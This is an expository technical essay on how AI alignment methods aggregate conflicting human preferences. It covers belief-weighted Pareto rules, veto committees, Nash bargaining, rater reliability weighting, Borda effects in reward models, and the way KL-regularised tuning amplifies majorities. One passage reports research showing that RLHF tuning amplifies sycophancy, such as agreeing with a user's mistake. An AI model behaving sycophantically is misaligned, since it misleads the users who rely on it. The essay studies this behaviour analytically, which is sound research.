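The general rule follows from looking at complete plans, which specify what the agent will do after anything it might observe. Critch and Russell let the agent choose between plans at random, so any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. It follows that every efficient plan, meaning one that can't be improved for one person without making it worse for the other, maximises

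w_A × (Alice's expected utility) + w_B × (Bob's expected utility)

for some starting weights w_A and w_B, with each expectation taken by that person's own beliefs. Alice's expectation is a sum over everything the agent might observe: the probability she gives to each observation, times the utility she expects after it. Once the agent has made an observation h, its later actions affect only the part of the sum that belongs to h. So from then on it should maximise

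w_A × P_A(h) × E_A[U_A | h] + w_B × P_B(h) × E_B[U_B | h],

where P_A(h) is the probability Alice gave to h, allowing for the agent's own actions, and E_A[U_A | h] is the utility she expects after it. Each person's weight has in effect been multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, both multipliers are equal and the weights stay in their original ratio, which gives Harsanyi's formula.

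The weights can shift quickly. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and five events occur in a row. Alice had given each event a probability of 0.8, and Bob had given each 0.4. Each event doubles Alice's weight relative to Bob's, so the final ratio is 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which gives Alice about 97% of the total weight. In the cake example, a ratio above 2 to 1 is enough for one of them to get the whole cake. But if they had been 60% sure of their respective colours, seeing the cake would have moved the ratio to only 3 to 2, and the robot would still have cut the cake in half.

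### A bargain or a form of suppression

Bob could not fairly say he was tricked, because when he agreed to the plan he thought each event would probably not happen, and each one that didn't would have tripled his weight relative to Alice's. The rule also does not favour the majority. If 99 people give each event a probability of 0.4 and one dissenter gives it 0.8, the dissenter starts with 1% of the weight and has 24% after five events happen and 91% after ten. The rule therefore serves people with unusual but accurate beliefs better than any vote would.

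But the rule gives people's wishes less weight when their forecasts are wrong. Bob gets no cake because he was wrong about its colour, though he wants cake as much as before. Robinson's examples suggested that a system can ignore a person's false beliefs, but that poor forecasting doesn't make the person's wishes worth less. Only the agreement justifies treating Bob this way.

The agreement to bet looks worse to an outsider than to Alice and Bob. If the true chance of red is r, the bet gives Alice an expected 30r units of utility and Bob 30(1 − r), while half a cake gives each of them 20. Alice does at least as well by betting only if r is two thirds or more, and Bob only if it is one third or less. Both can't be true, so at least one of them accepts the bet by mistake. If their utilities are comparable, giving one person the whole cake also produces 30 units in total, while sharing it produces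 40. An adviser who cared about both would probably tell them to share the cake.

Critch and Russell partly guard against hasty bets by assuming that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already changed their own as far as they want to in response. They also note that such contracts may attract both sides to a shared AI system, provided that people will still uphold the deal after its bets are settled. After five bad forecasts, Bob has a strong reason to want a new deal, and if he can leave, the arrangement may not last.

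People who never agreed to bet their influence have a much stronger complaint. If a developer applied this rule to the public without asking, those with less access to good information would steadily lose influence over decisions that affect them. Ordinary training on human feedback doesn't shift raters' weights this way, because a rater who compares two replies makes no forecast for the system to check.

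### Committees with vetoes

Weights make it possible to trade one person's interests against another's. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes agents that never do this. For example, a two-member committee might order pizza and change its order only if both members agree. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it won't swap one topping for the other.

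From the outside, this looks like a single agent with incomplete preferences. It keeps whichever topping it has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap freely. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. A market, for example, has no utility function of its own because its behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and they won't redistribute it if any of them would lose.

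A veto lets any member block changes that would make them worse off, however unpopular their wishes. But it also makes it harder to change the starting point, so a minority would gain little from a veto over an assistant that already served it badly.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to allow a set of weightings, a middle ground between a full veto and a single weighting. Suppose the weightings range from 30:70 to 70:30 between Ann and Bob, and the agent accepts a change only if it is a net gain under every weighting. The agent would accept a change in which Ann gained 3 units and Bob lost 1, since even at 30:70 the weighted gain is 0.9 and the weighted loss is 0.7. It would refuse if Ann gained only 2. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers people who are unsure which utility function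 is theirs. Its Pareto condition prevents society from ignoring any combination of their possible utility functions, so society's set must include a weighted sum for each combination.

### Why a committee might give up its vetoes

In a later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that members of such a committee would do better to contract with one another, and that the contracts would turn the committee into an agent with one utility function. Suppose two kinds of offer are equally likely. One gives A 3 units and takes 1 from B, and the other gives B 3 and takes 1 from A. If each member can veto, the committee refuses both kinds and nobody gains. If A and B agree in advance to accept every offer, each can expect to gain an average of 1 unit per offer (half of 3 minus half of 1). The committee then acts as if it were adding up their utilities with equal weights.

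A contract needn't treat members this evenly. Suppose 90% of offers help A and only 10% help B. If the committee accepted everything, B would lose 0.6 units per offer on average, so B would refuse. But B still gains if the committee accepts all the offers that help B and fewer than a third of those that help A. An agent that weighted B three times as heavily as A would be indifferent to the offers that help A, so it could behave this way. A member helped by few offers can therefore get a large weight in return for giving up a veto. Raters have no veto to give up, which is one reason not to expect a trained model to weight minorities so heavily.

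Wentworth and Lorell's argument is about what members would gain, and it is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that any capable agent must have complete preferences. People usually defend that stronger claim with a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) explains that an otherwise rational agent that breaks some requirement would, in some situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what it would face. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences might pay a penny for each swap and end up with what it started with.

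Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem extends this result to completeness. The standard theorem about expected utility assumes completeness and doesn't mention exploitation, and the other results people cite either assume completeness too or are only about beliefs. Thornley's example of an incomplete preference is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would take the egg if we added a dollar to it, but someone who can't compare them might still not know which to take.

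Such a person could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off. But their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a simple policy that prevents this, under which the person never chooses anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they never preferred the egg to the album.

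A critic replied with a proof that an agent must avoid cycles if it puts a price on every swap and can't be exploited. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it is about cycles, not completeness. The critic agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition but thought the definition was odd. Others doubt that refusing the egg from now on really differs from preferring the album.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen takes up that doubt with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. Petersen also disputes Wentworth and Lorell's claim that incomplete preferences lead agents into plans that are worse by their own standards. An agent can look ahead and rule out any plan that another available plan beats outright.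 Petersen proves that this protects the agent even under uncertainty, and that its preferences don't gradually become complete as long as no new options appear.

A committee that planned ahead in this way would accept both kinds of offer in the even-handed example, since that plan is better for each member than refusing everything. So the waste comes from applying vetoes to one offer at a time. Even so, by Critch and Russell's geometric argument, any efficient plan maximises some weighted sum. The committee need not commit to a set of weights in advance, but once it picks an efficient plan, its behaviour will match some set of weights.

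### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among such plans in 1950. Each person has a fallback, dᵢ, which is the utility they get if there is no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks:

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ)

In the committee that rarely gets offers that help B, every offer is rejected if A and B fail to agree. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the committee accepts about 19% of the offers that help A, which gives A a gain of 0.4 units per offer and B a gain of about 0.13.

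*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) places Nash bargaining in a family of methods that maximise a geometric average, which is calculated by multiplying quantities instead of adding them. This is equivalent to maximising the average of their logarithms. Suppose an assistant can vary its replies, 75 people want direct replies and 25 want cautious ones, and each person's utility is the share of replies that suit them. If p is the share of direct replies, the sum of utilities is 75p + 25(1 − p), which is highest when every reply is direct. The product is p⁷⁵ × (1 − p)²⁵, which is highest at p = 75%, so the minority gets a quarter of the replies, matching its share of the population. This mix could maximise a weighted sum only if each of the 25 counted three times as heavily as each of the 75.

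Multiplying people's gains prevents anyone from ending up with nothing, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If one person reports gains twice as large, every product doubles and the best option stays the same, so nobody benefits from exaggerating how strongly they feel. But the result depends heavily on each person's fallback, which is what they would get without an agreement. If the 25 could count on a fifth of the replies being cautious without an agreement, they would end up with 40% cautious replies instead of 25%.

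An agent that multiplies people's expected utilities together violates the independence axiom. If it has one banana to give to Ann or Bob, and whoever gets it has utility 1 while the other has 0, giving it to either of them makes the product zero. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. The agent therefore strictly prefers the toss to both of its possible results, which an agent that follows the independence axiom never does. *Unpacking geometric rationality* attributes this preference for mixing to multiplying utilities.

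Many people share the agent's preference for a coin toss, since it seems fairer than picking Ann. But if Bob wins the toss, an agent that looks only at the present faces a product of zero again. It would pay a penny for another toss, then another, and never hand over the banana. It can avoid this by keeping to the original plan, on the grounds that Ann had her chance. Its decision to give Bob the banana then depends on something that could have happened but didn't, which defenders of the independence axiom regard as irrelevant.

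## How conflicting labels become one reward score

Developers train a reward model by collecting comparisons from raters, cleaning the data and fitting a score to it. Each step affects how much weight a dissenting rater gets, though developers seldom set out to choose these weights.

### Cleaning the labels

Zhang and colleagues describe majority-vote labels as standard practice, but these labels do not record how close each vote was. Agreement filters, such as the one from Wang and colleagues, delete outlying ratings.

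Reliability weighting keeps every vote but gives some raters more weight than others. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979, for problems such as combining several doctors' assessments of the same patient. It works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match that guess.
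3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In the simplest version, with two possible answers, a rater with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because their votes are no better than a coin toss.

Suppose seven raters each judge ten pairs of replies. In four of the pairs, only one reply includes a safety warning. Four raters always prefer the reply without the warning, and the other three always prefer the reply with it. All seven have the same preferences on the remaining six pairs, but each of the four who dislike warnings clicks the wrong button on one of them, no two on the same pair. The three who like warnings never make a mistake.

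| | Matches with the majority | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who dislike warnings | 9 of 10 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Each of the three who like warnings | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.41 |

After one round, each careless rater counts for more than five times as much as each careful one. When the four careless raters prefer a reply without a warning and the three careful ones prefer the reply with it, the formula gives odds of about 1,900 to 1 that the reply without it is better. If one of the four sides with the careful raters on an eleventh pair, a majority wants the warning. But the majority's weights add up to 3.41 and the minority's to 6.59, so the label still goes to the reply without the warning.

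If a rater matches the majority less than half the time, the logarithm is negative, so the rater's vote for a reply counts as evidence against it.

Like Condorcet's jury theorem, the method assumes that there is a correct answer and that raters make mistakes independently. These assumptions suit measurements like pulse rates, where a doctor who keeps recording a different number from everyone else is probably careless. Neither assumption holds for three raters who share a preference for warnings, but the formula still treats their shared view as three sets of independent errors.

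### How much of the disagreement is error

Filtering out disagreement does little harm if it mostly removes mistakes, but it probably removes more differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues examined by hand samples of reply pairs that raters disagreed on. The length of the replies played a part in 38% of the cases from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in a reply, which some raters may miss or forgive, played a part in 14% and 24%.

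They also tested what reward models learn from divided votes. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on majority labels and another on every vote as a separate example. On MultiPref pairs where people agreed, the first version gave the reply it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the second. Keeping all the votes made the model's predictions less confident overall.

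But training on all the votes instead of majority labels didn't help the model tell which pairs of replies were divisive. If it had, the model's scores for the two replies should have been closer together where people disagreed. When a divisive pair was compared with one that wasn't, the divisive pair had the smaller gap in scores 46% of the time with majority labels and 44% with all the votes, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores for each reply, instead of a single number, reached about 62% and predicted people's choices just as well.

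When a language model supplies the labels, they may not show disagreement at all. Zhang and colleagues had a model compare the replies in MultiPref, and it picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When people disagreed on a pair in which one reply complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the model chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Those labels would mostly have gone against raters who preferred a refusal, however many of them there were.

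Asking for a single best reply also hides how many others people would accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) open *Hidden Consensus* with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more judges, so keeping only the most popular reply would discard others that most judges accepted.

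That 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they saw, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted replies and doesn't establish that they shared particular views. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, which would have scored the runner-up instead of discarding it. Since the discarded replies had majority support, the study is only indirect evidence about minorities.

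Research on predicting individual raters provides more direct evidence. Gârbacea cites Fleisig and colleagues (2023), among others, as finding that models mispredict minority raters' preferences even when they predict the majority's well.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose a developer skips the cleaning and trains on every vote. Under idealised conditions, the Bradley–Terry model then ranks replies by their Borda scores. A reply's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins, across the whole population, against randomly drawn alternatives:

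Borda(y) = the average, over alternatives z, of P(y ≻ z)

Here P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give assumes that the developer knows this share for every pair and that each reply y has its own score, r(y), which training can set freely. It goes as follows:

1. Let d = r(y) − r(z) be the gap between two scores. The model predicts that a share s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) of people will prefer y. If the true share is P, the training loss for this pair is −P log s(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − s(d)).
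2. The slope of this loss, as d changes, is s(d) − P. So training widens the gap if the model underestimates y's support against z, and narrows it if the model overestimates that support.
3. Each reply takes part in many comparisons, which may push its score in different directions. At the minimum, these pushes cancel out. The average of s(r(y) − r(z)) over all alternatives z therefore equals the average of P(y ≻ z), which is y's Borda score.
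4. Define f(t) as the average of s(t − r(z)) over all z. Step 3 states that Borda(y) = f(r(y)). Since f rises whenever t does, a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward score.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equality in step 3 in a 1929 paper on tournament results. The model gets each reply's average support right but can be wrong about particular pairs of replies.

For example, let A be plain help, B be help with a warning, and C be a refusal. Of 100 people, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

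| | Support against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain help | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B, help with a warning | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C, refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60 people prefer A. If we set A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

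In this case the voting rule protects the minority. The 40 people rank plain help last, while the 60 all rank the warning (B) second, so nobody objects much to B, which also happens to be the minority's favourite.

Majority-vote labels reverse the result. A beats both of the others, B beats only C, and C beats neither, so the reward model learns to rank them A, B, C. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Here it exactly reproduces the ranking of the 60, and the training data contain no record of the 40's preferences. The scores also have no natural limit, because the model can always fit unanimous labels better by widening the gaps between scores. They stay finite only if the developer penalises large scores or stops training.

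The 60 can fairly object to the first result, though, because refusal determines whether A or B wins even though nobody ranks it first. If A and B were the only replies, A would win by 60 to 40. If the developer draws pairs at random, with A and B equally common and ties counting as half, B gets the higher score only when refusals make up more than a fifth of the replies. A model that refused less often when generating replies for comparison would therefore shift the reward from B to A without anyone changing their mind.

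Near-copies have the same effect. Adding several reworded refusals would raise B's score relative to A's, because everyone prefers B to each of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, though the developer still has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as close.

This protection has two limits. First, with only two kinds of reply, a Borda score is the reply's share of the vote, so the larger group always wins. If the developer had offered raters only plain help and a refusal, the 60 would have got plain help with or without majority labels. Second, the rule mostly protects people from replies they hate, rather than giving them the distinctive ones they love. If 40 people rank a reply first and the other 60 rank it last, it scores 0.4, which a bland alternative can easily beat.

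### How strongly people feel

A comparison records which reply someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), treat this missing information as part of a wider problem they call hidden context. Preference learning assumes the model can see everything that influences the raters' choices. When the model can't, it may combine their answers in strange or undesirable ways.

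If raters always pick the reply they prefer, the data don't show how strongly they prefer it. Real raters are less consistent. People with a weak preference sometimes choose the other reply, so their choices reveal a little about how strong it is. The Bradley–Terry model captures this. If one unit of utility is the difference at which a person picks their preferred reply 73% of the time, they pick it 88% of the time at two units. At ten units the figure is almost 100%, so a difference of twenty units would look the same.

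Suppose 60 people prefer A to B by two units and 40 prefer B to A by ten. The 60 choose A 88% of the time and the 40 almost never do, so A wins about 53% of comparisons. A would win the same share if all 100 people preferred it by 0.11 units. A reward model trained on these comparisons would give A the same small lead in both cases, even though in the first case choosing A gives the 60 people a total of 120 units, while choosing B would give the other 40 a total of 400.

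Halpern and colleagues report a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues on how far this can reduce average utility. Gölz and colleagues put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number η (the Greek letter eta) to describe how decisively raters choose. If a person's utilities for two replies differ by g, they pick the one they value more with probability 1 / (1 + e^−ηg). The distortion of a policy is the highest achievable average utility divided by the policy's average utility, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. The first population above fits this description with η = 10 and utility differences of 0.2 and 1, and its ratio is 400 to 120, or about 3.3.

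If the assistant always gives the reply with the highest Bradley–Terry score, its worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². Training can therefore lose more welfare when raters are more decisive, because their choices reveal less about how much they care. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. A method that works directly from the comparisons, without a reward score, reaches that limit.

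These bounds describe the worst case and don't show that real reward models lose this much. The loss falls on whoever cares most, which is not always a minority, and a small group with mild preferences gains because comparisons don't record intensity. But people who face a serious risk from some kind of reply will often be both few and intensely concerned, so comparisons will often give their preferences too little weight.

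A 50–50 split might come from people who don't care or from two camps with strong opposing views, and one answer from each person isn't enough to tell which. Asking each person more than once would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person are enough, under mild assumptions, to work out the mix of preferences in the population. How long someone takes to answer may also give some indication of how strongly they feel.

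### When everyone's preference loses

When each reply's score can be set independently, a reply that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some third reply also prefers y to that reply, so y does at least as well as z against every other reply. Since y also beats z directly, its Borda score is higher.

Real reward models compute scores from features that many replies share, so they can't score each reply independently. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the guarantee can fail under this constraint. Their proof covers linear scores, which are weighted sums of the features, and applies to Bradley–Terry training among other methods.

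In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the problem using one rater and three replies. To put numbers on their example, suppose the rater cares about clarity twice as much as detail.

| Reply | Detail | Clarity | Rater's own score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

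The rater prefers X to Z and Z to Y, and the developer records all three comparisons correctly. The reward model has one weight for detail and one for clarity, and their squares must add up to 1. The best fit under this limit puts nearly all the weight on detail. X differs greatly from Y and Z in detail, so scoring X far above them reduces the loss a lot. Y and Z are so alike that getting their order wrong barely increases the loss. The model therefore ranks Y above Z, even though its only rater prefers Z.

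The limit on the weights matters because a model with unlimited weights could make every score gap arbitrarily wide. Disagreement among raters has a similar effect, even when no one sets a limit. A wide gap on a disputed pair fits one side's votes slightly better and the other side's far worse, so training keeps the weights from growing large. Disagreement about some replies can then lead the model to reverse a preference that all raters share about others.

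Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating written principles, as well as people, as voters. If the voters are helpfulness and harmlessness, a reply could get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and suitable limits on its parameters. Their construction uses eight replies for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Two groups, one with two thirds of the votes and the other with one third, agree about only one pair of replies, and the model ranks that pair incorrectly. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind language models.

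*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how often this happens with ordinary data, rather than in cases built to produce it. The paper tests linear rewards on rankings from a study of AI-assisted deliberation, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements. It uses a sample of 500 groups and describes each statement by 768 numbers from a standard text-embedding model. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.7% of the pairs on which a majority but not everyone agreed.

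Nasipuri and colleagues also tried a method that penalises the model directly for such reversals. It cut them to 0.4% and 1.7%, so the 768 features could represent most of these preferences, though the Bradley–Terry fit had failed to capture them. But the figures come from the rankings the researchers used for fitting, so they don't show how either method would treat new statements.

Reversing a unanimous preference hurts everyone, so it doesn't suppress dissenters. When the model reverses a majority's preference, the people outvoted on that pair get what they wanted, though only by accident.

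According to Hollender and Kraiczy, a fitted linear reward model never goes against a preference that all the raters share if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between replies equally and all the differences have the same length. Equal coverage without equal lengths is not enough. In the example, as many comparisons would depend on clarity as on detail, and all would count equally. Developers could get closer to these conditions by rescaling comparisons and collecting more of the rare kinds.

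### Averaging people's preferences

Under those ideal conditions, we can work out exactly how the Bradley–Terry model combines the preferences of people who disagree. We represent each person's preferences as a list of feature weights, called a preference vector, such as (0.5, 1) for the rater who cares twice as much about clarity as detail. Only the vector's direction affects how a person ranks replies, so we scale every vector to length 1.

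The loss for a comparison that the model gets right by a margin m is log(1 + e^−m), which equals log(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)) − m/2. The first term is the same for m and −m, so when the comparisons cover every direction equally, its total depends on the length of the model's vector but not its direction. The second term adds up to a constant times how closely the model's vector lines up with each person's. The best-fitting model therefore points in exactly the direction of the average of everyone's preference vectors.

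Researchers have also explicitly proposed averaging preference vectors to combine moral views. Noothigattu and colleagues, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), applied this method to data from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should harm. They used about 18 million comparisons to estimate a vector for each of 1.3 million participants, then averaged the vectors.

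Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how a minority fares under this method. They assumed two groups, with identical preferences inside each group, and cases that vary evenly in every direction. Two groups whose vectors are at an angle φ then disagree on φ/180° of all cases. The average lies somewhere between the two vectors. If it is at an angle ψ from the majority's, the minority gets its way in ψ/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority with a share α of the population, the geometry gives

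tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 25% minority | By a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 24.6% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 20.5% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 8.8% | 25.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 2.9% | 11.0% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share of the disputes. It comes close when the groups disagree about only a few things, but the shortfall grows as they disagree about more. It wins hardly anything when they disagree about almost everything, which is when a minority most needs protection.

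This calculation gives everyone's vector equal weight, so by that measure the method doesn't discount the minority. The shortfall appears only when we count how many disputes each group wins. A 25% minority wins a dispute if the case matters more than three times as much to its members as to the majority, measured by the gap between the two options' scores. Many cases meet that condition when the groups differ moderately, but few do when the groups are nearly opposite, because a case that matters a lot to one side then usually matters about as much to the other.

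*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found a similar pattern in real data. It used Moral Machine answers to compare voting rules and a single model trained on people from every country. Five rules designed to be proportional produced much less inequality and left the less satisfied voters better off. The single model performed much like approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals for each decision. The paper presents this as a sign of bias towards plurality and majority opinions.

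In Feffer and colleagues' analysis, the minority does worse if people report their preferences strategically. If a quarter of the population is in the minority, its members can pull the average at most about 19.5° away from whatever the majority reports. The majority can always offset this by exaggerating in the opposite direction, until the average matches the majority's true preferences exactly. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach an equilibrium, meaning that neither group can gain by changing only its own report.

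For a 25% minority, an equilibrium exists only if the groups are less than about 160.5° apart, and for a 40% minority the limit is about 138°. Beyond these limits, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, and the outcome depends on which group changed its report last.

This result concerns what well-informed people could do. Feffer and colleagues argue that group members needn't coordinate, but everyone would have to know the group sizes and the direction of the average. They also let people report a vector directly, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine only answered dilemmas. As with other voting procedures, an organised campaign is a more likely threat than raters working alone.

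The obvious fixes also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each feature weight, instead of the mean, removes any individual's reason to lie. But with two groups, the median is the majority's vector, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following their preferences gives each group its exact share on average, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have called this unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked.

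### Whether the shield survives cleaning

The Borda effect protects a minority only if its votes reach the reward model unchanged. In the earlier example, 40 people want a warning and rank plain help last. They agree with the majority on only one of the three pairs of replies, preferring a warning to a refusal. Reliability weighting would put their accuracy at one in three and give them a negative weight, so their votes against plain help would count in its favour. A filter that drops raters who often disagree with others would remove them altogether. Majority labels count their votes equally but discard the size of each majority, which let the compromise win.

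Of these cleaning steps, only the weighting and the filter penalise people for dissenting. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a divided vote, so it requires neither step when the disagreement is about values. If a developer keeps every vote and includes compromise replies in the comparisons, those 40 people have a real chance of getting a reply they can accept. If the only choices are to help or refuse, keeping every vote preserves their objection in the data but doesn't change which reply scores higher.

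## How tuning a policy can enlarge a small majority

A reward model that learns from every vote can represent a 60–40 split quite accurately, as a small gap between two scores. When developers then tune an assistant on those scores, it may still give the majority's reply almost every time. How often it gives the minority's reply depends largely on how strongly they penalize it for drifting from the starting model.

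### The formula for a tuned policy

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the probability after tuning, and r(y) the reward. Tuning maximises

(average of r(y)) − (1/t) × (average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))),

where both averages are over the tuned model's own responses. The second average measures drift, and its technical name is the KL divergence. Halpern and colleagues call t the tilt strength. A larger t makes drifting cheaper. The best possible policy is

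π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(t × r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a short proof:

1. Multiplying the objective by t turns it into the average of log(π₀(y) × e^(t × r(y)) / π(y)).
2. Let π* be the policy in the formula. Since π₀(y) × e^(t × r(y)) equals Z × π*(y), the objective is log Z minus the average of log(π(y) / π*(y)).
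3. That last average is the drift of π from π*. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. Log Z doesn't depend on π, so π* is the best choice.

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer response A and 40 prefer B, and the starting model gives each half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between their scores is log(60/40), or 0.405. Tuning with a tilt of t multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.405t), or 1.5^t. The tuned model gives A 60% of the time at a tilt of 1, 88% at 5, and 98% at 10.

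| Support for A and B | Share of A at tilt 1 | At tilt 5 | At tilt 10 | At tilt 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 88% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, 2025) put the usual settings of t between 10 and 100. If that range is right, the first column of the table is the unusual case. (They and Xiao and colleagues write the penalty as β, which is 1/t, so a small β means a strong tilt.)

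Real training may not reach the optimum the formula describes, because developers stop early or the model can't represent it exactly. The effect of a tilt also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling t. Majority-vote labels are therefore worse for a minority than the table shows, because the gap may be far larger than 0.405 before tuning begins.

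### What the tilt enlarges

The starting model can raise or lower the majority's share of the output. If 60% of people prefer A but the starting model gives the minority's response, B, 90% of the time, A makes up only 14% of the output at a tilt of 1 and 46% at a tilt of 5. At a tilt of 10, A makes up 86%.

Tuning also makes the highest-scoring response more common, even when it isn't the majority's favourite. In the earlier example, the Borda effect put help with a warning about 0.31 above plain help, even though most people preferred plain help. If the starting model gave plain help, help with a warning and a refusal equally often, a tilt of 10 would make the assistant give help with a warning about 95% of the time, and plain help would almost disappear.

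Many different responses can also express the same view. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that tuning makes a type of behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, more common when the average of e^(t × r(y)) is higher among responses with the behaviour than among those without it. At a strong tilt, the best few responses of each type largely determine these averages.

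For example, suppose two views start out equally common. Every reply expressing the majority's view gets a reward of 0.405. Of the replies expressing the minority's view, 90% get a reward of 0 and 10% get a reward of 1, perhaps because they are unusually well written. At a tilt of 1, the majority's view gets 56% of the output, but at a tilt of 10, the minority's view gets 97%. The amplification almost vanishes if the starting model already gives one view nearly all the probability, because there is little left to move.

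A developer can get a similar effect without changing the model by generating N replies and showing the user the one with the highest reward. If two replies are equally likely, the lower-scoring one appears only if all N attempts produce it. That happens one time in 16 with four attempts and about one time in 1,000 with ten. The size of the gap in reward makes no difference, so a 51–49 split gives the same result as 99–1.

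### Preference collapse and its correction

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which minority preferences have almost no effect on a tuned model's responses. They note that with no penalty for moving away from its starting point, a model would always give a response that 51% of people prefer. But their main argument is that the penalty itself creates a bias, because it pulls the model towards a starting point that nobody chose for its fairness, and that this happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

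Suppose 80% of people prefer A, but the starting model gives A only 1% of the time and B 99%. At a tilt of 1, the tuned model gives A about 4% of the time. The large majority still loses because the starting model favored B so heavily. So the term covers two different problems. A weak tilt can preserve the starting model's bias, while a strong one can exaggerate a narrow lead among the raters. Xiao and colleagues discuss the second problem mostly in an appendix, where they note that at a tilt of 10, a response with over 70% support gets more than 99% of the output.

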